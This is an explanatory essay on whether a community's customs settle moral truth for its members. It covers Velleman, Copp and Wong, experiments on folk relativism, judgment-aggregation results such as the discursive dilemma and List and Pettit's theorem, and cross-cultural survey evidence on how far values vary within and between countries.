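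Velleman then asks why a community's customs should give anyone reasons. He answers that people need to live with others, and to do so they have to understand one another quickly. We can't work out from scratch whether each stranger is joking, angry or offended. We rely on knowing what people around us usually take seriously, and we make ourselves understandable by mostly reacting as they do. Shared ways of thinking, feeling and acting grow out of this need, and they determine what counts as a reason for what.

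Velleman still leaves dissenters some room. He imagines a community that admires rich people. A member who says they all admire the wrong sort of person can defend herself by asking what they want from a role model and showing that the rich don't provide it. Her defence must eventually rest on attitudes that her neighbours find ordinary. Someone who says that he doesn't admire a certain millionaire, and gives no reason, "can do without ordinariness, but at the cost of doing without justification".

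All the dissenters in the 99-member community could pass this test. One group can appeal to the accepted practice of letting patients refuse treatment, the other to mercy, and Ruth to the principle about innocent life. So the test explains how people with opposed views can each have a justification, but it doesn't identify which view is true for the community. A reformer would fail the test if her objection to a cruel custom had no connection with anything her neighbours cared about, even if later generations came to think she was right.

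Velleman allows for progress. He counts some ways of life as more advanced because they better help people understand themselves and one another. But he says this isn't a moral standard. A society that allowed some people to humiliate others might still rank high by this standard if everyone understood exactly who could humiliate whom.

He also admits in a note that he writes as if everyone belonged to exactly one well-defined community, which he calls a false but helpful idealisation. It is less helpful for deciding which group's values count. He argues, for instance, that Westerners can't say a Kikuyu mother in Kenya has reason not to have her daughter circumcised unless they can find that reason in the Kikuyu way of life. But if Kikuyu mothers disagree with one another, or also belong to churches that oppose the practice, it matters a great deal whose way of life we examine.

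### Copp and Wong on the limits of a moral code

In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), David Copp distinguishes a society's true morality from what its members currently believe. According to his society-centred theory, every society needs a moral code so that its members can live together successfully. Something is wrong relative to a society if it breaks the code that the society would be rationally required to choose. That choice depends partly on needs that all societies have, such as maintaining their population and system of co-operation, and partly on what the particular society values apart from morality.

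On this view, a lone dissenter could be right even if the elders and everyone else had chosen their code badly. Copp also expects the justified codes of different societies to be quite similar, because they must all promote things like physical survival, self-respect and friendship. His later paper *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* argues that his theory allows that "certain things are simply wrong to do, without any qualifications".

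A community's needs probably rule out a code that permits random killing. It is much less clear that they settle whether to allow assisted dying, because a community could survive and co-operate under a strict rule or a permissive one. The answer would then have to depend on the community's values. If a third of the members care most about independence, a third about continuity with their ancestors and a third about avoiding pain, someone has to explain what the community as a whole values. So Copp's theory gives the least help in the cases where members are most likely to disagree.

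David Wong also thinks that human nature limits which moralities can be true, but he expects more variety within the limits. In his *pluralistic relativism*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, morality serves to promote both social co-operation and individual flourishing. People are partly self-interested, so any adequate morality must include some form of reciprocity, or returning good for good. It must also leave room for personal relationships, such as those within families, where people develop as agents and acquire an identity. More than one morality can meet these requirements. For example, two true moralities may both include individual rights and the general good as values but rank them differently.

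Wong thinks this best explains what he calls *moral ambivalence*. Sometimes we disagree with someone about a moral question, recognise that she is reasonable to hold her view, and become less confident that our own answer is the only right one. Ruth might feel this about a neighbour who nursed a dying parent as devotedly as Ruth nursed her grandfather, but who came to believe that helping the parent die would have been right.

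Moral ambivalence can arise between neighbours as easily as between distant cultures. This creates a difficulty for Wong, who says that a society's culture selects among the moralities that human nature allows. If the 99 members' culture supports both Ruth's ranking and her neighbour's, it doesn't select either.

Wong says more about living with such disagreements than about ending them. Serious moral disagreement is inevitable, so he argues that any adequate morality must include a value he calls *accommodation*. People who disagree should avoid coercion, try to learn from one another, look for compromises and preserve their relationships. He bases this on morality's function of promoting co-operation. Because morality has that function in every society, accommodation is one of the less relativistic parts of his theory. The elders would then have a reason not to shun the dissenters even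 if the elders' position were among the true ones. Of the four philosophers, Wong has the most useful advice for a divided community, although he leaves open whether assisted dying is wrong for its members.

### How people judge moral disagreements

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people are *objectivists*, who think that when two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them must be wrong. Early experiments supported this. In one, participants considered a disagreement about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and about 78% chose an answer on which only one side could be right.

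In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that participants gave such answers because they imagined two people from the same culture. They gave questionnaires to 223 philosophy students at Baruch College in New York. The students read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thought the act was wrong and somebody else thought it was permissible. The researchers randomly varied who the other person was:

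- *Same culture:* Sam, an ordinary student at their college.
- *Other culture:* a member of the Mamilons, an invented Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture.
- *Extraterrestrial:* a Pentar, an invented being with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

The students then rated their agreement that at least one of the two must be wrong, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. A study of 151 students in Singapore found the same pattern, but weaker. When 61 students in South Carolina judged all three cases side by side, the averages were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so they apparently thought the cases called for different answers.

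Three more studies tested other explanations. One varied both where the act took place and who judged it. Moving the killer and the stabber from the United States to Algeria made no overall difference, but changing the judge's culture still did. This is a problem for Harman's theory if we read it as an account of how people ordinarily talk, because he thinks the standards must be ones that the person acting accepts.

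Another study found that students were not relativists about everything. When a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, or about whether pasta grows on trees, students' average agreement that one of them must be wrong was 5.5. For moral cases, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, it was 3.3.

The last study asked some students how much they agreed that at least one belief must be *incorrect*, and others how much they agreed that at least one person must lack *good reason* for their belief. For the moral cases, average agreement was 2.9 with the first statement and 4.4 with the second. For the non-moral cases the pattern reversed, at 4.7 and 3.0. So the students didn't just mean that the Mamilon had reached a reasonable conclusion from limited evidence.

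These results are good evidence that many people don't apply objectivism to every moral disagreement, but weaker evidence that people are relativists about groups. Answers varied widely in every condition of the first study, with standard deviations of about 2 on the 7-point scale, so the answers of many students must have been far from the average. The researchers also didn't compare, say, two classmates of the same religion with two of different religions, so we can't tell which of a person's groups the students thought mattered.

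Other research suggests that disagreement can make people less objectivist even within one society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more likely to give objectivist answers about robbery than about abortion, and more likely to do so when they think others agree. If a society's code settled the truth for its members, a dispute between two of them about abortion should have a right answer, just as one about robbery does.

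None of this shows whether relativism is true, just as a survey of how many people think heavy stones fall faster than light ones wouldn't show whether they do. But the experiments weaken the argument that objectivism deserves extra credibility because it fits what ordinary people already believe. Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that people don't hold a single view for a philosophical theory to fit. The same person may think that a classmate must be mistaken about a killing but that a stranger from the Amazon need not be.

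## What the mathematics of combining judgments shows

Copp's theory requires someone to work out what a divided community values as a whole, and the hospital and the newspaper face much the same task. The obvious method, a majority vote of the members on each question, can give a community views that contradict one another, even if every member's views are consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

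Suppose Daniel, who grew up in the 99-member community, is dying in the hospital and has asked for help to die. The hospital wants to know what the community thinks, so the members consider three claims:

- P: Nothing can relieve Daniel's suffering.
- Q: Ending suffering like his outweighs preserving life.
- R: Assisted dying is permissible in his case.

All 99 members agree that R is true exactly when P and Q are both true. The mercy faction, whose members think it is sometimes right to end an innocent life, accepts all three claims. Ruth's faction agrees that nothing can relieve Daniel's suffering, but denies that ending it outweighs preserving life. The treatment faction, whose members compare assisted dying to stopping a treatment, thinks ending such suffering would outweigh preserving life, but believes a different drug would control his pain.

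| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercy faction (33) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth's faction (33) | Yes | No | No |
| Treatment faction (33) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 66 to 33 | Yes, 66 to 33 | No, 66 to 33 |

Each faction is consistent, but majorities accept P and Q and reject R, even though P and Q together imply R. This can happen because the majorities for P and Q have only the mercy faction in common.

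The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had found it in courts in the 1980s. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Two think the contract was valid and two think the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract, but only one thinks both. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each issue separately and draw the conclusion that follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson seems to have noticed a problem of this kind as early as 1837.

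### List and Pettit's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine judgments, so a better rule might avoid the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a large class of rules can't. They looked for a rule that would turn members' yes-or-no judgments into judgments for the group and meet four conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works whatever the members think, as long as each of them has a view on every claim, doesn't contradict herself and accepts whatever follows from her views.
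- *Anonymity.* The result stays the same if members swap opinions with one another. Thirty-three votes for R count equally whether they come from Ruth's friends or from her opponents.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim. If the support of certain members is enough for P, the support of the same members is enough for Q.
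- *Collective rationality.* The group's own judgments are as complete and consistent as each member's, and the group accepts whatever follows from them.

No rule meets all four conditions when a group of two or more people considers two separate claims and their conjunction, the claim that both are true. In Daniel's case, R serves as the conjunction.

The example of the 99 members shows why. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the community's view on a claim can depend only on how many members accept it, and that the same number must have the same effect for every claim. Sixty-six members accept P, 66 accept Q and 66 accept that R is false, so the community must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept the opposite of each to have a complete set of views, so it holds that P and Q are false but R is true. That is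 also a contradiction, because R implies both P and Q. Even an eccentric rule, such as letting the minority decide, fails in this way.

A similar pattern of opinion can occur in any group of three or more with an odd number of members. In a group with an even number, an equal split over R is enough to cause a problem, because a rule that treats all claims alike must then accept both R and its opposite, or neither.

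A similar result holds without systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is a demanding condition. Franz Dietrich and Christian List later proved a theorem that allows different rules for different claims, as long as the group's judgment on each claim depends only on members' judgments on that claim. They also replaced anonymity with the much weaker requirement that the group accept anything its members unanimously accept. For a sufficiently rich set of connected claims, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the views of one particular member. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of options follows from this result.

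### The escape routes and their costs

A community can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. If the members vote only on the premises, P and Q, and accept whatever follows, they will tell the hospital that assisted dying is permissible for Daniel, although 66 of them think it isn't. This procedure gives up systematicity, because the members' opinions about R no longer decide the community's view of R, but it lets the community give reasons for its answer.

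The procedure can even commit a group to a conclusion that nobody in it accepts. List and Pettit imagine workers who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to give it up only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. If each of three workers doubts a different one of these premises, every premise passes by two votes to one, and the workers give up a pay rise that all three wanted to keep.

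Someone also has to choose which premises the members vote on. The elders' teaching rests on two other premises, the principle about innocent life and the claim that assisted dying falls under it, and each of these also has 66 supporters. If the members vote on these, the community concludes that assisted dying is always wrong, including for Daniel. The same 99 people therefore permit or forbid his assisted death depending on which pair of premises they vote on, without anyone changing their mind. They can't safely vote on all four premises, because all four would pass and the results would contradict one another. List and Pettit acknowledge that nothing independent marks some premises as having priority over others, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

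This result gives the newspaper an unexpected defence. Although most members reject the elders' teaching, it follows from two claims that most of them accept. But the defence is weak because the premises about Daniel support the opposite answer equally well.

The members could instead vote only on the conclusion. They would reject R by 66 to 33, which respects their opinions about what the hospital should do. But if the hospital asked why, they would have no agreed answer, because rejecting R consistently requires rejecting P or Q, and a majority accepts each. List and Pettit's examples of groups that need to give reasons include a church that must account for itself in public. The problem can also build up over time. List and Pettit describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and who must decide in September whether to cut spending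 elsewhere.

A more elaborate procedure picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' own. We can measure closeness by counting how many individual judgments the community would have to overrule. Adopting the mercy faction's views would overrule 132, since each of the other 66 members disagrees with them on two claims. Adopting either of the other factions' views would also overrule 132, and rejecting all three claims would overrule 165. So the procedure ends in a three-way tie. As Moen (2021) points out in *Eliminating Group Agency*, it needs a tie-breaking rule.

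The community already gives up anonymity, since the elders decide. If one elder has the final word, the community's views will be as consistent as hers. But if nine elders vote and split three ways, as the members did, the council faces the same dilemma. Either way, the members' opinions no longer affect the result. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which an authority steps in only when the members' votes conflict, and members can appeal its decision.

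The community could also give up completeness by taking a position only when a large enough majority agrees. With three claims, a threshold of more than two-thirds rules out contradictions. Here that means at least 67 of the 99 members, but P, Q and the rejection of R have only 66 each, so the community would have no view on anything the hospital asked. List and Pettit think that most groups could get nothing done under such a rule. That is a good objection to using it in a company or a government, but a religious community can sometimes leave a question to its members' consciences. For moral commitments, this may be the option that sacrifices the least.

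The remaining hope is that the members' opinions will fall into a helpful pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the contradiction can't arise if the members can line up from left to right so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The 99 can't do this now. To meet this condition for both P and Q, the mercy faction has to stand between the other two, but for R it has to stand at one end. If the treatment faction came to reject Q as well, the members could line up with Ruth's faction in the middle, and the majority's views would be the same as hers. Discussion might produce this kind of order, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

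List and Pettit also consider letting a group hold contradictory views or ignore what its views imply, but they reject both options because such views could hardly guide action.

The dilemma can also arise when a moral question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the hospital requires a period of medical assessment before an assisted death, followed by a period of reflection. One faction wants ten days of assessment and no reflection, another wants no assessment and ten days of reflection, and a third wants ten days of each. The median, or middle, answer is ten days for each period, which adds up to twenty, but the median answer for the total is ten. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove new theorems about questions of this kind. They judge aggregation rules by whether they give consistent results, resist strategic voting and tend towards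 the truth, and conclude that the median does reasonably well, though imperfectly. A relativist could accept the first two tests but would ask what truth the community's answer is supposed to approach.

### Can a group have views of its own?

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit infer from these results that some groups are agents with beliefs and goals of their own, which we can't explain by looking only at what individual members believe and want. A group that acts on its views, and has to defend them to members and outsiders, needs those views to be consistent. A rule that decides each claim by the members' opinions on that claim can't guarantee consistency unless the group accepts one of the drawbacks above. So such a group will sometimes need to hold a view that differs from its members' opinions on the same question.

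Two communities could have members with exactly the same opinions about Daniel, yet one could permit his assisted death by voting on P and Q while the other forbids it by voting on R. Someone who knew every member's opinion of R could not tell which community was which. List and Pettit make a related argument in *Group agency and supervenience*, concluding that a group's judgments depend on its members' whole sets of judgments and not on their opinions claim by claim.

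An individualist can accept this conclusion. Members do the voting on premises, so the two communities differ in a fact about individuals, and a group's views still supervene on such facts. According to a review of *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's main philosophical interest lies in the tension between treating group agents as irreducible and explaining the social world through individuals. The tension is less serious if "irreducible" means only that a group's view of R isn't a function of its members' views of R.

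The summative account has a bigger problem. If a community holds whatever most of its members hold, this community holds P and Q and rejects R. A defender can reply that the community has inconsistent views, as the public does in many opinion polls, but a moral commitment has to guide conduct, and a doctor could not follow all three views.

Moen objects that the argument for group agents assumes that people vote sincerely. Suppose the community votes on P and Q, and Ruth's faction cares most about preventing an assisted death. If its members know how everyone else will vote, they can vote against P even though they believe it. P then gets only 33 votes, and the community rejects R after all. In Moen's main example, a committee decides whether to give an academic a permanent post. Voting on premises, voting on conclusions and looking for the closest consistent set all produce the same result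 if the members vote strategically. The result depends on whether they care more about the decision or the reasons for it. Moen concludes that the members control the group's views, so treating the members as the agents explains more.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a group controls its own mind, at least where members know one another's votes and are willing to misstate their beliefs. But strategic voting doesn't bring the group's views back into line with its members'. After the vote, the community officially believes that Daniel's suffering can be relieved, while 66 of its members believe it can't.

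### Communities without a procedure

A harder question for communitarians is how many communities the argument covers. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, distinguishes between attitudes that people often confuse:

- An *aggregate attitude* is a summary of members' attitudes under some rule, such as the majority opinion in a poll.
- A *common attitude* is one that every member holds, with everyone aware that the others hold it too.
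- A *corporate attitude* belongs to the group itself as an agent, and guides what the group does.

We can calculate an aggregate attitude even for a demographic category, but only a group organised enough to form views and act on them can have a corporate attitude. Christian List counts courts, companies, universities and states as such groups, but not the people who happen to be in Times Square. We explain a stampede by how individuals affect one another, without supposing that the crowd wanted to run.

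The argument for group agents concerns corporate attitudes, so it applies to the 99 members only if they have a procedure, such as a vote or a council. Many communities that interest communitarians have no such procedure. French speakers in Quebec share a language and a history, but they have no procedure for deciding, as a people, whether assisted dying is wrong. Their majority opinions may well be inconsistent, but nobody has to correct them, because nobody has to act on all of them together. The theorem still applies to any attempt to summarise their opinions, but it gives no reason to think they hold a view as a body.

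The statement that a nation values free speech is therefore ambiguous. It may describe the state, whose courts and legislature can adopt a position that most citizens have never considered, or it may describe the citizens, in which case its truth depends on their attitudes and on how we combine them. Statements about a church are ambiguous in the same way, since a church may have both a governing council and millions of members who seldom read what the council publishes.

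Champagne (2014) remarks that teenagers regularly treat groups as agents without difficulty. But people talk just as easily about what the markets want, so this ease doesn't show that groups are agents. A better reply is that loose communities also reason together, though more slowly. Neighbours point out contradictions, some people change their minds and a custom gradually shifts. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) examine how deliberation changes opinion within groups, and argue that List and Pettit's conditions don't naturally describe how groups behave. But if discussion brings the members to agree, their common attitude explains the result without a separate group agent.

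### Counting communities or counting persons

So far, we have assumed that we know whose judgments to combine. Suppose three communities of 100 people share a hospital. Policy A would forbid assisted dying there and policy B would allow it.

| | Favour A | Favour B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 51 | 49 |
| East | 51 | 49 |
| South | 5 | 95 |
| All persons | 107 | 193 |
| Communities with a majority | 2 | 1 |

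A wins by 2 to 1 if each community has one vote, but B wins by 193 to 107 if each person has one. Both counts give their voters equal weight, so we can't use the anonymity condition to choose between them until we decide whether the voters are people or communities.

One reason to count persons is that the result of counting communities depends heavily on who lives where. If two of A's supporters in North swapped places with two of B's supporters in South, North would favour B by 51 to 49, and B would win by two communities to one. None of the 300 people would have changed their opinion. Another reason is that individual patients have to live with the policy. It is hard to explain to one of the 193 why her view should count for less because her neighbours agree with her.

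The case for counting communities is strongest when they are parties to the decision. If three churches founded the hospital on the understanding that each would have one vote, their members may have a duty to respect that agreement. People also give communities equal votes to protect small ones from large ones, but that reason doesn't apply here because all three are the same size.

North and East are almost evenly divided, and only South has anything close to a shared view. Counting communities, which a communitarian might defend on the ground that each community's moral view deserves equal respect, therefore lets two narrow majorities overrule South. If a community held a view only when more than two-thirds of its members shared it, North and East would have none, and B would win by 1 to 0.

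The hospital could apply each community's majority view to that community's patients instead of adopting a single policy. Then 197 of the 300 people would have the policy they favour for their own community, only four more than if B applied to everyone. But the 98 people in North and East who favour B would lose the option of an assisted death because of two-vote margins. Letting each patient decide would amount to adopting B, which those who think assisted dying is wrong for anyone would oppose.

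List says there is no fact about what a group thinks in aggregate without a rule for combining its members' attitudes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly argues that no standard of the collective will exists independently of a procedure. Developers who pool people's preferences to train an AI system also have to choose a procedure. A procedure can still be unfair, or wrong for a particular decision. If the hospital's founders had agreed to give each community one vote, B's supporters could fairly argue that the agreement should change, but they couldn't accuse the hospital of breaking it by adopting A.

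## Surveys of how far values vary within and between communities

Of the three invented communities that share a hospital, only South comes close to a shared view of assisted dying. International surveys have asked hundreds of thousands of people about their values, so we can check whether real populations are more like South or like its two divided neighbours. Most of these surveys compare countries, which are only a rough substitute for the communities that communitarians have in mind.

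### The intraclass correlation

Researchers usually summarise such surveys with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is the share of all the variation in a set of answers that lies between groups, not within them:

ICC = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in people's answers that lies between groups. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The ICC would be 1 if the members of each group all gave the same answer but the groups differed. It would be 0 if every group had the same average, however much the members disagreed.

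Members of two hypothetical communities of equal size, Hill and Vale, rate the acceptability of assisted dying from 0 to 100. Hill averages 45 and Vale averages 55. In both, the answers form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of members are within 15 points of their community's average. Each average is 5 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between the communities is 5², or 25. The variance within them is 15², or 225. The ICC is therefore 25 ÷ 250, or 0.10.

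The averages of Hill and Vale are 0.67 standard deviations apart, and the two curves overlap by about 74 per cent. If we picked one person at random from each community, the one from Vale would be the more accepting about 68 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other values of the ICC gives these results:

| ICC | Distance between the two averages, in standard deviations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
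| 0.02 | 0.29 | 89% |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 74% |
| 0.12 | 0.74 | 71% |
| 0.31 | 1.34 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 32% |

An ICC of 0.10 sounds negligible, but someone who moved from Hill to Vale would probably notice the difference.

A low ICC doesn't mean that the members of each group disagree. If almost everyone in Hill and Vale condemned torture, the two averages would be the same and the ICC would be 0, but both communities would condemn torture even on the summative account. The ICC would also be 0 if exactly half of each community condemned it. The ICC measures how distinctive the groups are, so we also need to know what people answered to tell whether members agree.

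### General values vary mostly within countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, examined three sets of data that measured values in different ways:

- one questionnaire that 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries had answered
- another that 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries had answered
- the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries

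Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) report in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that country explained, on average, only 2 to 12 per cent of the differences in individuals' values. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that there was more consensus than disagreement across countries, and that this refuted strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere agreed that values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence were very important. At least some of the low figures therefore reflect agreement between countries rather than disagreement within them. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values shared within a culture but not outside it.

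Other surveys have found a similar division. *Differences in work values* (2014) estimated that about 85 per cent of the variation in work values lay within countries. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analysed four measures related to morality among 50,396 people in 67 countries. Country accounted for 12.3 per cent of the variation in how central being moral was to people's idea of themselves, about 10 per cent in how much they valued co-operative behaviour such as helping relatives, and about 11 per cent in how much they said they would give to charity. It accounted for only 4.4 per cent of the variation in the size of their *moral circle*, the range of people and other beings they thought deserved moral concern.

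A different method gives similar results. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) used 22 measures of values, moral attitudes, trust and similar subjects from a World Values Survey of 86,272 people. They compared every possible pair of 60 countries (1,770 pairs) and calculated how much the answers overlapped. The average overlap was 84 per cent between countries and about 90 per cent between religious denominations. It was 96 or 97 per cent between women and men, and between groups that differed in age, income or education.

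The 84 per cent overlap is consistent with an ICC of about 0.10. The table shows 74 per cent for that ICC because it compares only two groups, Hill and Vale. When many countries vary around a common average, most pairs are closer together than Hill and Vale, so the average overlap is higher, at about 85 per cent.

Values differ more between countries than between other common groupings of people, but on most subjects a great many people could live in another country without their values standing out. These results give little support to the claim that a nation has its own values, in the sense that most of its people hold them and most foreigners don't.

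### Religion and sexual morality

The gap between countries is much wider on some moral questions. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, used the latest World Values Survey to compare many areas of life. Their main analysis covered 243 questions and 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the variation on questions about sexuality, 26 per cent on religion, 17 per cent on migration and 9 per cent on science and technology. People's ratings of the importance of family hardly varied between countries. Country did not account for more than half of the variation on any question.

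*Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”* (Saucier, Kenner and colleagues, 2015) found a similar contrast among students in 30 countries. Country accounted for an average of 34 per cent of the variation on questions about people's own religious practice and experience, compared with 12 per cent on questions about general moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and purity, and 8 per cent on the kinds of values that Fischer and Schwartz studied.

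The 60-country comparison contains even sharper contrasts. It combined seven questions about whether behaviour such as abortion and homosexuality is justifiable, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The median score was 1.1 in Pakistan and 7.1 in the Netherlands, and Hanel and colleagues found that the two countries' answers overlapped by only 6 per cent. At least half of the Pakistani respondents must have given the lowest rating on all or nearly all seven questions. Even the simple summative account therefore implies that Pakistanis as a group condemned most of this behaviour.

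However, overlap can be low even when most people in both groups hold the same view. In the same survey, most people in both India and Libya trusted science, but their levels of trust overlapped by only 42 per cent because Libyans trusted it more.

Assisted dying is probably among the questions on which countries differ most. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes*, asked 1,456 students in eight countries how wrong they considered euthanasia, suicide, abortion, divorce and prostitution. On a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 5 (extremely wrong), average ratings across the five issues ranged from 2.1 in Finland to 3.8 in the Philippines. The averages and standard deviations for each country imply that differences between countries accounted for about a quarter of the variation in students' ratings. That share may be higher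 than usual, since the researchers chose four countries with a reputation for individualism and four with one for collectivism.

People can agree about general values but disagree about specific questions partly because they apply the same value to different things. Turkish people, for example, value equality as much as other Europeans do, but they support equality between men and women less strongly. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value such as loyalty or protecting the environment mattered. The typical examples differed between countries for several values. But in a second study, people could usually tell which value an example was meant to illustrate, even when it came from another country.

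People who all rate mercy and respect for life as very important can still disagree about assisted dying, so a questionnaire about general values could miss the disagreement that matters to a hospital.

The results on religion and sexuality are probably the most encouraging in these surveys for communitarians, because they show that some moral outlooks are distinctive to particular countries. But Palikot and her colleagues say that their data can't establish whether cultural norms caused the differences. Even on sexuality, more than two-thirds of the variation was between people in the same country.

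### Measurement error and national borders

Some of the measured variation within countries comes from errors in people's answers rather than real disagreement. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer differently after a bad night's sleep. These errors mostly cancel out in a country's average, so they add little to the variation between countries, but they do add to the variation within each country. *Differences in work values* points out that this makes the within-country share of the total variation too large and the between-country share too small.

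*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which followed 10,860 adults over 11 years, found that only 45 to 59 per cent of the variation in scores for seven values came from lasting differences between people. The rest came from the same person scoring differently in different years.

Suppose a survey finds that country accounts for 10 per cent of the variation, but only half of the remaining 90 per cent reflects lasting differences between people. Country then accounts for 10 parts in 55, or 18 per cent, of the lasting variation. On the same assumption, the 31 per cent for sexuality becomes 47 per cent. This adjustment is probably too generous to the communitarian, because some of the Dutch participants had really changed their minds, and people's views on homosexuality may be steadier than their views on the importance of excitement. Still, the finding that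 country never accounts for more than half of the variation may be partly due to surveys measuring individuals' views badly.

Other errors make countries look more different than they are. People in some countries may tend to choose the ends of a scale or to agree with whatever statement they are given. When Saucier and colleagues adjusted for how each student used the scales, the share of variation in religious practice and experience that lay between countries fell from 34 to 26 per cent. Questions can also mean different things in different places. A survey of how health professionals in California, urban France and urban China morally evaluated patients' substance misuse seemed to work differently in each country, so comparing the countries' averages is risky.

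A more basic problem is that a country contains many communities, some of which extend across its borders. In *Roles of values in the risk factors of passive suicide ideation*, young adults in the United States and Japan rated how well their own values matched those of their friends, family and country. The Americans' average ratings were 5.5 for friends, 5.2 for family and only 3.9 for country. The Japanese averages were much closer together, at 4.6, 4.6 and 4.4. At least for these Americans, the country was a poor proxy for the groups whose values they felt they shared.

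Smaller groups might therefore account for more of the variation than countries do. *Differences in work values* mentions earlier research that found more variation in values between organisations than between countries. But any agreement within a firm or circle of friends may arise because its members chose one another. The results for religious denominations are also inconclusive. An average overlap of about 90 per cent suggests that denominations aren't very distinctive, but the comparison grouped Catholics in Brazil with Catholics in Poland, who have probably never worshipped together. A better test would ask members of several hundred congregations the same moral questions, then repeat the survey a few years later to separate lasting differences from noise.

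### Schwartz's reply

Communitarians can accept these numbers and deny that they matter. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who had helped to find that values vary mostly within countries, developed a reply of this kind in 2014. He argued that culture is a normative system outside individual minds, which people encounter as pressure from laws, schools, markets and families, rather than a set of values that most members hold. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) quotes his description of culture as a "latent, hypothetical construct" that we can only infer from its manifestations.

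On this view, individuals differ because the same pressure affects people differently, depending on their temperament, experiences and place in society. Speed limits work similarly. Drivers on a road with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour travel at many different speeds, but if we compared the average speeds on a hundred roads, we could make a good guess at which had the lower limits. Schwartz thinks that averaging people's values likewise removes most of their individual differences and gives an indication of the culture they share.

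The statistics support part of this argument. A *reliable* average is one that would come out much the same if researchers drew another sample from the same group. For groups that each supply *n* people:

reliability of the averages = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups ÷ *n*)

With one person from each group, the reliability is the ICC. Hill and Vale have a between-group variance of 25 and a within-group variance of 225. With 1,000 people from each, the reliability is 25 ÷ (25 + 225/1,000), or about 0.99. Chance would typically move each average by only about half a point, small compared with the 10 points between them. So researchers can rank countries accurately even if they can say very little about any particular citizen.

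But high reliability is easy to achieve with large samples. If country accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation, country averages based on 1,000 people each would still have a reliability of about 0.91. We could also reliably measure the average shoe size in each country without supposing that shared norms produced it. Reliability shows that the averages differ by more than chance, but not that they measure a culture.

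Witte and his colleagues object to the averages themselves. Psychologists normally add up a person's answers to several questions only if the answers tend to go together, because otherwise the total has no clear meaning. When researchers average the people of a country, they treat each person like one question in a test of the culture. Witte and his colleagues argue that this makes sense only if people's sets of priorities go together in the same way. If half of a community put obedience first and independence last, and the other half did the opposite, the average would place both values in the middle, an outlook that nobody in the community would have.

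They propose describing a culture by the distribution of its members' priorities instead. Researchers would match each person to one of ten typical patterns, or to none if no pattern fitted well, and then compare how common each pattern was in different countries. For the 99-member community, this method would show three factions of 33, which is much more informative than the average opinion. Schwartz could reply that he never claimed the average person was typical. That defence is fair if the average is only a sign of the culture, but he then needs other evidence that the culture exists.

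### Whether a survey could refute the reply

No figure for the share of variation in values that country accounts for would refute the general claim that a normative system exists outside individual minds. Country accounts for about 10 per cent, and Schwartz can say that culture lies outside people and affects them unevenly. If it had accounted for 60 per cent, he could have said that culture has a powerful effect on what people think. If it had accounted for none (an ICC of 0), the reason could have been that all the countries had the same culture.

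His claim that averages reveal the system is more open to disproof. If the averages from students and teachers ranked the same countries completely differently, or were unrelated to a country's laws and schools, it would be hard to believe that they reflected a single culture. The averages should also predict something about individuals that those individuals' own values don't.

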